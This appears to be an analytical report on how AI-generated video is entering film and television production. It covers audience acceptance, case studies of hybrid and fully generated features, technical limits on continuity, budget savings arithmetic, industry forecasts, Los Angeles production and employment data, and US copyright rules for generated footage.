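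A film whose makers openly say that they generated it isn't a forgery, since they aren't deceiving anyone. Objections that depend on deceit therefore don't apply to it. Dutton's point still does, because viewers can hardly admire an actor's performance if there wasn't one. (They might admire the writing, or the judgement of whoever picked the best of several hundred clips.)

On this view, how footage was made should matter much more for some parts of a film than for others. Many viewers care whether a star really hung from an aircraft, but hardly anyone cares whether a camera crew travelled to the street in an establishing shot. Erwin's method combines real actors with generated surroundings, so it uses the model where viewers have least reason to mind.

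Film audiences have also accepted a good deal of substitution. Marni Nixon sang most of Audrey Hepburn's songs in *My Fair Lady*, which won the Oscar for best picture, although the substitute in that case was another person. Even if a philosopher is right that origin affects a work's value, most people may ignore it when they choose what to watch. Experiments that label the same work as human-made or AI-made are a better guide to behaviour than the philosophical argument.

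### Where refusal could hold and where it could fail

Audiences seem most likely to refuse AI-generated video in prestige drama and films with famous actors, which people watch largely to see someone perform. They seem less likely to refuse it in advertising, which few people watch for the performances, or in short serials watched on a phone to fill ten minutes. Animation falls somewhere in between, because its viewers don't expect to see actors on screen, but some care about the drawing or the voices.

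Davis concedes much of this, expecting AI films to serve as background viewing and as cartoons for children. Children's cartoons are important to Netflix, which says it spends about 5% of its content budget on children's animated series and expects them to supply 8% of viewing hours. It spends the same amount on live events, which supply 1%, but regards the two categories as equally valuable, partly because live events bring in new members. If parents accepted AI-generated cartoons from YouTube, Netflix would have a problem even if cinema audiences across the country refused AI films.

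Viewers also can't refuse AI-generated shots they don't know about. Affleck used AI "for lots of things" in *Animals*, a Netflix film from October 2026, but was reluctant to say where, comparing it to a magician revealing the hidden rabbit before the show (The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals*). Film-makers kept quiet about their tricks long before AI, so this needn't mean he fears a boycott. But without that information, viewers who object to generated shots can avoid them only by skipping the whole film.

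### The questions that divide the positions

The disagreements between these two positions and the case for rapid displacement come down to six questions:

- Can generated video make long works? If a model can hold a face and a performance together for two hours, control over detail is no longer scarce, and the studios lose one of their defences.
- What does it save? Small savings would leave most production as it is. Large ones could pay for more ambitious films or for fewer workers, depending on what the studios do with the money.
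- What do the rules permit? Copyright law affects whether a studio can own what it generates, and union contracts affect whom it can replace. New competitors without such contracts may have a freer hand.
- Can viewers tell? If they can't, studios can mix generated shots into ordinary films without anyone noticing.
- Do they mind when they know? The refusal argument fails if they don't, and so does the hope that human performance will stay scarce however good the models get.
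- Does the history of CGI carry over? Studios absorbed CGI and went on to spend more, but CGI needed large teams of artists, and generated video may not.

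## What generated video has made so far, from single shots to whole features

Film-makers have used generated video for single effects shots, for the settings around filmed actors and for entire features. It has worked best in single shots. The features get the most publicity, and most of the figures about them come from the companies that made them.

### Single shots

The 2025 Argentine science fiction series *El Eternauta*, made for Netflix, includes an AI-generated shot of a building collapsing. Netflix executive Ted Sarandos told The Guardian that AI let the team work ten times faster than usual and at a fraction of the cost, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Netflix didn't describe its process or publish the hours behind the tenfold figure, so the figure remains his estimate.

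It is plausible, though, because a collapsing building suits the technology unusually well. In CGI, artists have to model the building, break it into pieces and simulate the dust for a few seconds of footage. A video model generates the whole event at once, and the rubble doesn't have to land in exactly the right place because viewers don't know where that is. The shot also needs no dialogue.

Later series used many more AI-generated shots. The second season of Jon Erwin's biblical drama *House of David*, made for Amazon, had more than 350, Wired reported in 2025. Even with that many, each shot can be made fairly independently, because a shot of an army on a hillside, for example, only has to match the shots around it.

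Advertising can work the same way. The agency Genre.ai made a commercial for the gaming company Kalshi for less than $2,000. It generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 usable ones, or 20 to 27 attempts for each. The agency's head, PJ Accetturo, pasted a full description of the scene into every prompt to keep the look consistent. An advert can also show different people in each shot, so no face has to stay the same from one shot to the next.

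### Filmed actors in generated surroundings

Erwin's *Young Washington*, which put filmed actors into generated settings, has the clearest commercial result of any hybrid production so far. Doug Liman is using AI alongside real actors, writers and craftspeople on a film about Bitcoin, according to *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (Chris, 2026). Chuck Russell, who directed *The Mask*, has co-founded a company to combine live actors with generated environments. He told Screen Daily that AI was "a wild horse" that would run away with a story if the film-maker lacked discipline.

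The hybrid method avoids the hardest part, which is generating an actor's performance. The crew films a real actor, so the face, voice and timing stay consistent from shot to shot, and a director who dislikes a line reading can ask for another. The model generates only the background, such as a street, where viewers are much less likely to notice that a window has moved between shots.

*Critterz* is an animated film about forest creatures that OpenAI is backing. Under the plan announced in 2025, artists would draw the characters, AI tools would turn the drawings into footage, and human actors would provide the voices. Before making the film, the producers set a target of finishing it in nine months instead of the usual three years, for less than $30 million. Digital Trends' *Hollywood's first AI-assisted animated film Critterz is heading to Cannes* calls it "AI-assisted", which fits the amount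 of human work planned.

At Cannes in 2026, critics "viciously panned" Steven Soderbergh's partly generated documentary about John Lennon, according to Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film* (2026). Stereogum's writer clearly dislikes AI filmmaking, and the bad reviews don't establish how much the generated parts were to blame.

### *Hell Grind*

*Hell Grind* is the best documented of the fully generated features, because Higgsfield made it to advertise its software. According to the company's press release, printed in The Philippine Herald as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, a team of 15 directors, cinematographers and editors generated the film in 14 days for under $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. Screen Daily reports that the film-makers had developed the idea and script over several years. The remaining budget of less than $100,000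 could hardly cover normal wages for that work.

Higgsfield's Alex Mashrabov said a conventional film comparable to *Hell Grind* would cost about $50 million. He may be right, but a team with half a million dollars could not have afforded that film. A closer comparison is *Obsession*, a horror film with live actors that reportedly cost $750,000 and has grossed over $300 million, according to Digital Trends. Generated video allowed *Hell Grind* to include an underworld, a Tibetan temple and feudal Japan on a budget that would normally confine a film to a few rooms.

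People did more of the work than "fully generated" suggests. Accetturo interviewed two of the directors in *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*, for the newsletter pjace. The team divided the script among several directors and designed each character and location as still images. They then built rough sets in Blender, with coloured shapes in place of characters, and had Claude turn these layouts into prompts for the video model. The prompts averaged 3,000 words, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The A.V. Club. A lead editor assembled the scenes, and the team added film grain and glow to soften the digital look. All the performances were generated, which surprised Accetturo.

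The reviews were poor. Chris, editor of the film site JoBlo, wrote that the film "screamed 'AI' from beginning to end", with a jittery frame rate, weightless fights and something wrong about the eyes. He conceded that the characters looked fairly consistent, and wasn't sure he would have known the film was generated if nobody had told him. He found the dialogue painfully awkward, but people wrote the script, so a better video model wouldn't have fixed that. Judging by the trailer and the opening 20 minutes, Ruimy (2026) thought in *‘Hell Grind’* that it looked more like a tech demo than a film. Barlow (2026), a technology editor, was no more impressed. The full headline of *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* adds that Hollywood "can stop worrying, for now".

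*Hell Grind* has had private and industry screenings but no normal release, so there are no box-office takings to judge it by. The Cannes festival said it was not part of the official programme. Notebookcheck reported that in late May the public could see only the first episode, about 22 minutes long, and that people who registered on Higgsfield's website for the second found it wasn't available yet. Higgsfield says it isn't in the content business. Its co-founder Mahi de Silva said in TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’ Wants to Teach You* that studios would get mixed signals if they thought Higgsfield meant to compete with them.

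In August Higgsfield followed it with *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute comedy about London rappers who steal a boat full of cash. It uses the licensed likenesses of two fighters and a livestreamer. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) reports that the film took four weeks to make and had a budget of $2 million, half of it for AI use. Semafor thought the human screenwriter's writing was the best thing about the film, but complained that it looked too polished and that one character takes a violent beating far too calmly.

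Higgsfield spent more on its second film, made three months after *Hell Grind*, even though it had every incentive to show falling costs. Computing cost roughly $9,000 per finished minute, up from about $4,200. The company may have used more expensive models or rejected more takes.

### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

Zack London, who posts science fiction shorts as Gossip Goblin, made *Gods Don't Give Gifts* with Edward Saatchi's Fable. It opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026, and CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) called it the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. That claim depends on the word "major", because Hooroo Jackson had released an animated feature in July 2024. According to Jackson's *DreadClub*, one person made it in six months for $405. The 2026 Tribeca festival accepted *Dreams of Violets*, a generated feature in live-action style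 by the brothers Ash and Pooya Koosha. Its press release, carried as Morningstar's *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, also claims a first for the film.

London's film took far more labour than *Hell Grind*. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that, by London's account, a team of about 31 worked 60 hours a week for a year. That is a small crew by Hollywood standards, but if all 31 worked throughout, which is unlikely, they put in some 97,000 hours, or nearly fifty years of ordinary full-time work for one person.

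Human actors perform all the voices, and people made the music. beoinfo's *‘There are no rules’* (2026) describes an actor, a director and a composer in a Stockholm booth, working carefully on a monologue for a poetic Scottish gorilla. The musician Grimes also appears briefly in person. London calls the method a new form of CGI, for images that would otherwise be too expensive to make.

The film's structure and setting also suit the tools. It tells four separate stories, according to *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters* (Takahashi, 2026), so most characters have to stay consistent for only one part of the film. It is set in a future where people have altered their bodies beyond recognition. In a fight between a man and a mollusk, viewers have no strong idea of how the mollusk should move.

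Early reviews were mixed, according to Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*. The Los Angeles run lasts one week, until 10 December, and London and Fable haven't published a budget, so the film's finances are still unknown. The real commercial test comes on 22 January 2027, when it is due to open widely. (The Academy has ruled it ineligible for the animated feature Oscar.)

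Saatchi told Takahashi that the trailer had 16 million views, and he compares the opportunity to *Iron Lung*, a horror film that a YouTuber distributed himself and turned into a hit. In *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, Cheng (2026) treats the release as a possible test of whether audiences will accept generated films. The test will be imperfect because London already has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers who like his generated shorts. A success might not carry over to a film-maker without them, but it would be quite discouraging if the film failed even with that following.

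### Why long work is hard

Clip length is the limit that has eased most. Each generation for *Hell Grind* produced about 15 seconds of video, and leading models now produce up to 30. Shots in the film's first 25 minutes average just under six seconds, so either length is enough. Both are still too short for an unbroken five-minute take, but most films don't need one.

Keeping details consistent from one shot to the next is harder. Each clip starts from fresh noise, and nothing carries over from the previous one unless the user supplies it. "A woman in a red coat" describes millions of women, so the model will produce a different one each time. A photograph narrows the choice, but it shows her from one angle with one expression. The model still has to generate the back of her head, which may look different in the next shot.

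Film-makers therefore prepare reference sheets. The *Hell Grind* team drew each character from the front, from the back and in close-up, in many emotional and physical states, with props such as skateboards. They made three versions of the main museum: intact, wrecked, and dark for the climax. A director on another Higgsfield production, about Vikings, found he had to blur the tiny faces in full-body pictures because the model otherwise gave the finished character cartoonish features.

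OpenAI says that in earlier models characters drifted, products changed shape and longer sequences broke down, but that recent models keep continuity across shots. Chris's view of *Hell Grind* is consistent with this: he found the character designs fairly consistent, if not convincingly human. Vendors claim more than the evidence supports, however. Higgsfield's *Seedance 2.5* promises that a user can reference a face once and the model will hold it "through every shot". Yet Higgsfield's *How to make a cinematic AI short film with Seedance 4K* (2026) tells users to make a better reference sheet when a face drifts between scenes, and working creators were still complaining about changing faces in November.

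Fine-tuning goes further than reference images, because the developer continues training a model on pictures of one character or visual style until the model reproduces them more readily. Runway agreed to do this on a large scale for Lionsgate, with a custom model trained on the studio's film archive. It also worked with the television company AMC to bring its tools into production and marketing. TheWrap reported in September 2025 that the Lionsgate project had run into trouble, partly because a single studio's library was too small to build such a model on. Studios' archives may therefore give them less of an advantage over start-ups than they hoped.

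Extending a clip creates another kind of error. To continue a shot, the program gives the model the last frames, and the model generates what follows. If the face in those frames is slightly too smooth, the model copies the smoothness as part of the face and adds a small error of its own, and the next extension starts from both. Training on real footage makes this worse because it gives the model little training in correcting its own errors. If each extension preserved 95% of a likeness, four extensions would leave 81% of it and twenty would leave 36%. The 95% figure is invented for illustration, and likeness isn't really a single number.

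Filmmakers usually avoid this by cutting to a new shot, which can be generated from the original reference sheet so that errors don't accumulate. The director of the Viking film first generates a wide shot of a room, takes a screenshot of the overturned tables, and uses it as the background for every close-up. Each close-up is then based directly on the wide shot rather than on a chain of earlier shots. Models such as Kling 4.0 can extend a clip to two minutes, which is long enough for nearly any shot in an ordinary film, but a longer clip doesn't by itself produce a scene with several camera angles.

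### Getting one detail right

In a scene with several characters, many things have to come out right in the same clip. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that generating such scenes still felt like playing a slot machine and that some shots took hundreds of attempts.

Suppose a shot has to satisfy twelve conditions, such as who stands where, who holds the sword and which way each person looks, and the model meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. All twelve come out right in 0.7¹² of attempts, or about 1.4%, so the team needs 72 attempts on average. If the model improves to 90% per condition, the average drops to fewer than four. Real conditions aren't independent and these percentages are made up, but a fairly modest improvement in a model should still be able to make a crowded scene affordable.

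The other approach is to leave less to chance. The coloured shapes in Blender fix the positions before the model generates the clip. Higgsfield says Seedance 2.5 can also edit one region of a clip without regenerating the rest, so a team could keep eleven correct details and repair the twelfth. If that works reliably, it matters more for film-making than longer clips do.

Acting has improved the least. A director can tell an actor to say a line as if she already knows the answer, but with a model the director has to rewrite the prompt and choose from the results. The *Hell Grind* team found that crowded dialogue came out rushed, so they wrote in pauses. To keep voices consistent, they repeated a short description of each voice in every prompt, but one character still picked up a British accent and then lost it. Seedance can also fit a recording of an actor's voice to a generated face. London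 used human voices for the whole film, which suggests he thinks vocal performance is worth paying people for.

### How many takes a feature needs

A 90-minute film with an average shot length of four seconds has 1,350 shots. Generating ten takes of each shot produces 13,500 clips.

Computing time isn't the obstacle to generating a feature. At the speeds Shykula and colleagues measured for five-second clips, a single processor would need 28 days to generate the footage with the faster model and 309 days with the slower one. A hundred processors would take about seven hours with the faster model and three days with the slower one.

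Someone also has to watch the clips, compare them and choose which to use. At a minute per clip, 13,500 clips would take one person 225 hours, or nearly six working weeks. That is very little time for a feature film, but it doesn't include writing, design, sound or editing.

But ten takes per shot may be optimistic. Higgsfield reports 16,181 generations for the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind*, or 64 per shot. At that rate the example film needs 86,400 clips and 1,440 hours of choosing. (The directors told Accetturo that they kept three or four cuts from every 20 generations, which would mean only five to seven takes each. The two figures don't fit together unless the company's total includes a lot of tests and failures that the directors weren't counting.)

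If the rest of *Hell Grind* was made like its opening, 15 people each had to get through about 290 clips a day for two weeks. They can't have spent long on any clip, which may be one reason the fights look weightless.

The effort is also spread unevenly across shots, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that nine-tenths of the 1,350 shots are easy and take five attempts each, while the other tenth take 200 each. The total is 33,075 clips, and the difficult tenth accounts for more than 80% of them. A sensible producer would rewrite those 135 shots or film them with actors. Combining generated and filmed footage therefore saves the most in the scenes where generation does worst.

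### What is practical now

Film-makers can already use generated video for establishing shots, crowds, destruction and backgrounds behind filmed actors. Netflix's use of it across hundreds of titles is strong evidence of this. De Silva says Higgsfield has also helped film-makers with reshoots and visual effects, where the model has existing footage to match. Short adverts are practical too, and at less than $2,000 an agency can afford to discard most of its clips.

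A stylised feature is possible if the team is willing to spend a year on it and has human voices for the performances. Saatchi is presenting *Gods Don't Give Gifts* to cinemas as animation because it feels more natural in that category. He is probably right, since people forgive flaws in a drawn face that they wouldn't forgive in a photographed one. Whether such a film can make money is unknown.

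A realistic drama in which the same few people talk to each other for two hours is not yet practical at the standard a studio would release. Ruimy said in May that he had yet to hear of a film-maker willing to use AI for a character-driven drama, though he assumed they existed. *Dreams of Violets*, which a festival chose to show, may be closer to that than *Hell Grind* is. Better models should reduce continuity errors, such as a character holding the wrong glass, but they will help less with scenes in which the actors don't seem to be listening to each other.

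## How much of a film's cost generation can remove

A tool that makes one shot ten times faster doesn't make the film ten times cheaper, because most of the budget goes on other things. To find the saving on a whole film, multiply each budget line's share of the cost by the cut in that line, and add up the results:

total saving = sum over all lines of (share of budget × cut in that line)

A 90% cut in a line that takes 5% of the budget therefore saves 4.5% of the total.

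### A $100 million film

The shares and cuts in this example are invented. The cuts are fairly generous to the technology, since they assume generated video replaces a good part of the shoot.

| Budget line | Cost | Cut | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent and development | $30m | 5% | $1.5m |
| Shooting | $35m | 40% | $14m |
| Post-production | $25m | 60% | $15m |
| Insurance, finance and other | $10m | 0% | $0 |
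| Total | $100m | 30.5% | $30.5m |

Some people in the industry expect about the same. Jamie Vickers, who co-wrote McKinsey's study of AI in film, later said in McKinsey's interview that studios that adapt well could make equivalent content with around 30% less effort. Affleck also gave a figure of 30% in 2024. These are all guesses, though, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Real budgets have different shares. The film researcher Stephen Follows, in *How do film budgets change as they grow?*, combined 107 budgets, from tiny films to studio blockbusters. Writers, producers, directors and leading actors took between 16% and 26% of the total, filming 56% to 74%, post-production 7% to 13%, and everything else 1% to 8%. On the biggest films, filming took nearly three-quarters. The example's 25% for post-production would suit only a film full of visual effects. (McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent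 film and TV production* puts pre-production and post-production together at about half of spending. Part of the gap is probably a matter of labels, because Follows counts set building as filming.)

On Follows' figures, a big film's budget might split roughly into 17% for talent, 72% for filming, 8% for post-production and 3% for the rest. The same cuts as before would save 34.5% of the budget, but more than four-fifths of that saving would now come from filming. If generation cut filming costs by only 10%, the total saving would drop to about 13%.

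The estimated saving depends mostly on how much of the shoot a production can do without, and studios have adopted AI most slowly in filming. Studio executives told McKinsey they expected efficiency gains of 80% to 90% in visual effects. But if a film spends 8% of its budget on post-production, eliminating that cost entirely would save only 8% of the budget.

Marketing makes the saving smaller again as a share of what the studio spends. If the studio spends $60 million promoting the film in the table, its whole outlay is $160 million, and $30.5 million is 19% of that. Real marketing bills can be higher. In a separate analysis of 29 blockbusters from the decade to about 2016, Follows found average budgets of $150.6 million and average marketing of $121.1 million. With discs, cinema prints, overheads and payments to stars included, each film cost roughly $400 million to make and sell. Cutting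 those budgets by 30.5% would have saved $46 million a film, or about 11% of the total. (Studios ship far fewer discs now, so the percentage would be higher today.)

Eleven per cent matters because the films' profits were small. Of the 29 films, 15 lost money, and the average profit was $14.8 million. If the studios had kept the whole $46 million, their average profit would have roughly quadrupled, so they have a strong reason to pursue even modest savings.

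### What a 90% saving would take

Even if shooting and post-production cost nothing, the film in the table would still cost $38.5 million, nearly all of it for talent, development, insurance and finance. To get the total down to $10 million, the producer would also have to cut those remaining costs by about three-quarters, which means no expensive stars and no expensive script. *Hell Grind* was cheap partly because it had neither. A film like that can cost 90% less than a blockbuster, but part of the saving comes from making a different kind of film.

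If the total includes marketing, a 90% saving would reduce it from $160 million to $16 million. Even if the film cost nothing to make, the studio would have to cut its marketing by nearly three-quarters to reach that figure, and a film without famous actors is unlikely to be easier to sell.

Animation has more room for savings because there is no shoot and artists' work makes up much more of the budget. Katzenberg's forecast of 90% was therefore less far-fetched for animation than it would have been for live action. But if artists accounted for 80% of the cost, removing 95% of their work would save only 76%.

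Computing costs are unlikely to stop a large production. At $9,000 per finished minute, the higher of the two rates for Higgsfield's features, a two-hour film would need about $1.1 million of computing. The people who write the prompts, choose the clips and fix the mistakes could cost much more, and any saving in the table has to account for their wages.

The producer Ryan Kavanaugh says that AI cut the budget of Doug Liman's Bitcoin film from a projected $200 million to $70 million, a saving of 65%. Фильм Про reports him as saying that the film used a team of 150 AI specialists and that costs outside the key creative talent fell from $130 million to $35 million. Talent costs must therefore have fallen from $70 million to $35 million. That drop is more than a quarter of the total saving, and video generation can't directly account for it. Perhaps the actors accepted less for a shorter shoot.

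*Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* (Zemler, 2026) gives the same final budget, so the lower figure seems reasonably firm. The $200 million figure is weaker, because Jed Weintrob, whose company worked on the film, said it would have been almost impossible to finance without the technology. If so, nobody was going to spend $200 million on it. Kavanaugh's company also provides the stages and the AI team.

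### McKinsey's estimates for the whole industry

McKinsey estimated the effects across the industry in a January 2026 study, which drew on its own interviews, industry data, client work and an analysis of ten earlier technologies. The study's headline figures measure different things, and only one is about efficiency.

The leaders thought a productivity gain of 5% to 10% was possible within the year in specific uses, mostly in development and pre-production. This estimate is based on their own reports of early trials and applies to single tasks. If storyboards took 2% of a $100 million budget, cutting their cost by 10% would save $200,000.

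McKinsey thinks some form of AI could address $10 billion of US spending on original content by 2030. That is about 20% of such spending, which implies a total of around $50 billion. "Addressable" means that AI could play some part in the work this money pays for, not that the money would be saved. If AI cut the cost of that work by 30%, the saving would be $3 billion, or 6% of the total.

McKinsey's largest figure, about $60 billion a year, is the revenue that could move to other companies within five years of mass adoption. The estimate is based on three earlier shifts: from stage plays to cinema, from scheduled television to streaming, and from long videos to short ones. Established businesses' revenue shrank by an average of 35% in the five years after the newer form became widespread, and McKinsey applied the same pattern to forecast revenue.

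This assumes that AI use overtakes the technology it competes with, and that the result resembles three cases in which the new technology succeeded. An average of three successful disruptions doesn't show how likely another one is. The $60 billion comes from a scenario of new formats and new ways of distributing them, which McKinsey considers the least likely of its three. The estimate also has no start date, because nobody knows when mass adoption will come. In the later interview, however, the co-author Alec Wrubel went much further, saying that $60 billion could be redistributed "over the next five years" if adoption goes as expected.

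The remaining estimate is that film and television distributors would lose $13.2 billion if open video platforms took another 5% of viewing hours. The platforms would gain $7.5 billion, or 57 cents for each dollar lost, assuming they still earn less per hour than the distributors do. They would gain more from the same hours if they could charge advertisers more.

Keeping their audience is worth more to the studios and streaming services than cheaper production. Even if AI made all $10 billion of the addressable work free, they would save less than they would lose from a 5% shift in viewing.

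### Who keeps a saving

McKinsey expects distributors, such as streaming services and the big studios, to keep most of what AI saves. The seven buyers that dominate US content spending can choose among many competing producers, and they can usually see what a production costs.

Suppose a producer cuts the cost of a series from $10 million an episode to $7 million. A streaming service that has read the budget won't want to keep paying $10 million, and if this producer won't lower the price, another will use the same method and charge less. The price should end up near $7 million plus the usual fee. A producer who adopts the method early can keep the difference for a while, which Vickers estimates at about three years.

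Digital cameras followed a similar course. They eliminated the cost of film stock and processing. Camera makers got some of the benefit, but in many cases distributors got most of it through higher margins. Developers of video models could get a larger share than camera makers did if one model were clearly superior and studios needed it. If open models stay close behind the best ones, as they have with chatbots, developers won't be able to charge much.

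Producers who own a popular character or story have more to bargain with, because nobody else can offer it. Stars may also claim part of a saving. The blockbusters in Follows' analysis paid an average of $36.6 million in bonuses and profit shares, mostly to directors, producers, writers and leading actors. If a cheaper film makes a profit where an expensive one would have lost money, people with a share of the profit should receive more. (Studios are good at accounting that shows a loss, so they may not.)

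A studio with heavy debt may have to use its savings from AI to pay interest before it can spend them on more films. David Ellison, who runs Paramount Skydance, says AI could let a studio test 15 to 20 versions of a film. But the company has $80 billion of debt, and its AI plans start in the back office, according to *David Ellison’s AI Plan* (Barmack, 2026). Back-office cuts also eliminate jobs, but they don't show up in any particular film's budget.

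### Why cheaper films can mean more spending

Suppose a studio expects a film to bring in $80 million after marketing and the cinemas' share. The studio would turn it down at a cost of $100 million, but would make it if generation cut the cost by 30.5%, to $69.5 million. The studio would then spend $69.5 million that it would otherwise have kept, and a crew would get work that it wouldn't have had.

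Whether total spending rises depends on how many scripts are in this position. With costs down by 30.5%, spending rises if output grows by more than 44%. Studios can also spend more on each film, as they did after CGI. Vickers said that in 2026 companies were approving shows that probably wouldn't have gone ahead without AI, and that this was already visible in some studios' and broadcasters' financial results.

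However, demand may not keep up. McKinsey projects that US spending on original content will fall by 2% a year, before accounting for AI, as buyers turn to sports rights and cheaply licensed programmes. Film and television now make up half the time Americans spend watching video, down from 61% in 2019.

Wrubel thinks the middle of the market could shrink sharply, leaving mainly expensive films and series from the big studios and work by a large number of small creators with better tools. Total spending could then stay steady while most of the companies that make mid-priced dramas closed.

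### Jobs and filming so far

The consulting firm CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives for groups including the Animation Guild and published the results in January 2024. Three-quarters said AI tools had already helped to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their divisions. CVL estimated that AI would affect about 204,000 US entertainment jobs within three years. That period is almost over, and employment in Los Angeles has fallen a long way, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

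*LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) gives local figures from a newer analysis by CVL and Los Angeles County. The county's film and television industry averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3% below the 2022 peak and 21.3% below 2019. Those percentages imply about 145,000 jobs in 2022 and 117,000 in 2019, so more than half of the fall since 2022 reversed the growth of the previous three years.

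That growth came during the streaming boom. American companies made 260 streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025. Their spending was hard to sustain. Fortune (2025) noted that one episode of *Stranger Things* cost $30 million and that Apple was reportedly losing more than $1 billion a year on streaming. Deloitte also cites falling income from cable television, inflation and higher interest rates as pressures on studios. Together, these pressures would have ended the boom even without AI-generated video.

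Los Angeles County also lost work to other places. Its share of the country's streaming series fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. The county still made slightly more of them (about 98, up from 90) because the national total grew, but it would have made around 143 if it had kept its share. Its production of cinema films fell by 52% over the same period, and CVL and the county attribute more than three-quarters of that drop to lost market share.

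This puts a rough limit on AI's part in the decline of film production. Films that went to another state or country were still shot with crews and cameras. If they explain at least 39 of the 52 percentage points, at most 13 are left for everything else, including the strikes, studios' caution and any shooting that generated video replaced.

Much of the work has left the United States. A report commissioned by several Hollywood unions found that the share of major studios' films shot at least partly in the US had fallen from 66% to 54%, and the share of television episodes from 96% to 70%. The share of film cast and crew on such productions fell further, from 72% to 43%, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026). That suggests the productions that left had large crews. The unions want government action to bring the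 work back, so they have reason to stress foreign competition, but CVL and the county also found that lost market share was the main cause.

On-location filming in the Los Angeles area fell by 16.1%, from 23,480 shoot days in 2024 to 19,694 in 2025, according to *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* by FilmLA, the non-profit that coordinates film permits there. A shoot day is one crew's permission to film on location during a 24-hour period. The 2023 strikes by writers and actors stopped most scripted production for months, but they can't directly explain why filming was still falling two years later.

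The decline has slowed in 2026. The Los Angeles area had 5,121 shoot days in the first quarter (FilmLA, *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming*, 2026), 4,711 in the second (FilmLA, *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production*, 2026) and 4,171 in the third (Fuster, *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, 2026). The total is about 7% lower than in the same nine months of 2025. California's larger tax credit has helped. Productions that received it made up 40% of scripted location filming in the third quarter, about double their share a year earlier.

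Mergers mainly threaten office workers. The LA County Department of Economic Opportunity (2026) estimated that Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery puts nearly 2,500 local jobs at risk, most of them in areas such as corporate and technology work. If AI takes over some of the same work, it will be hard to tell whether a particular accountant lost their job because of the merger or because of AI.

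National figures are less useful here. The US film and sound recording industries employed 321,700 people in June 2026, 3,600 fewer than in May, according to government data reported in *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026). One month's change is weak evidence, and the category includes music as well as film.

If generated video is already replacing shoots, this is most likely to show in commercials, because agencies can make short adverts with it for very little. Location filming of commercials in Los Angeles fell by 21.5% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 15.9% in the third, compared with a year earlier. The fall is consistent with agencies generating adverts instead of filming them, but commercials also don't qualify for California's tax credit (MyNewsLA, *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%*, 2026), which gives agencies a reason to film elsewhere.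 Reality television filming fell by even more in the second quarter, 39.9%, though generated video can't do much for programmes whose appeal is that they show real people.

FilmLA's count of shoot days can't show whether AI is displacing Hollywood production because it covers only filming on location. If a production moves from a Los Angeles street to a soundstage with a generated background, its shoot days disappear from the count, just as they would if it had moved to Vancouver. Location filming for online content rose by 16.3% in the third quarter, which FilmLA linked to short and vertical videos, so some of the new work that competes with Hollywood still needs a crew and a permit.

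## Copyright, union contracts and awards rules

No American law or Hollywood union contract forbids a studio from releasing an AI-generated film. The rules affect what the studio owns, whom it has to pay or consult, what it has to disclose and which awards it can win. Some slow displacement, while others only change its form. A court order against the companies that build the models would come closest to blocking these films.

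### What a studio can own

American copyright requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated material, or material where a human didn't sufficiently control the expression. The Office considered prompts alone insufficient control, given the technology generally available at the time. It leaves anything between a bare prompt and a hand-made film to case-by-case judgement.

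The courts have settled only whether a work made entirely by a machine can be copyrighted. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. A federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The justices can still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026). Because Thaler presented the picture as the machine's own work, his case couldn't settle how much human work is enough for copyright, which film-makers need to know.

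A studio that generates every image of a film but hires a writer, a composer, voice actors and an editor can own the screenplay, the music and the recorded voices. It can probably also own the edit, because copyright covers a person's creative selection and arrangement of generated material. If a crew films most of the picture and a model supplies only the effects, the film is copyrighted, but the effects have no copyright of their own. The studio should disclaim them when it registers the film, according to Privacy World's *Copyright Office Copyrighting AI Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control* (2025).

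Anyone who copies a whole AI-generated film infringes the studio's rights in the script, the music and probably the edit, but someone who uses one generated shot of a burning city in an advert may not be infringing anything.

Studios can live with losing the odd burning city, but characters are another matter, because they earn money from sequels, toys and theme parks for decades. If an artist draws a character and a model then animates the drawing, the artist's work is still visible in the output, and copyright covers it. The makers of *Critterz* planned to work this way. If somebody instead types a description and picks the nicest of fifty results, the studio may own the writer's account of the character but not its face. A rival might then be able to sell a doll with that face. (Trademark law would help with the character's name, and perhaps with its appearance once the public associated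 it with the studio.)

A studio can secure ownership of a character by paying an artist to draw it before generating any footage, which costs very little compared with the rest of a film. Sequels are even simpler, because a studio that generates new footage of an old character still owns the character. The ownership rule therefore mostly changes which jobs AI displaces, keeping some character designers in work but not helping carpenters whose sets a model has replaced.

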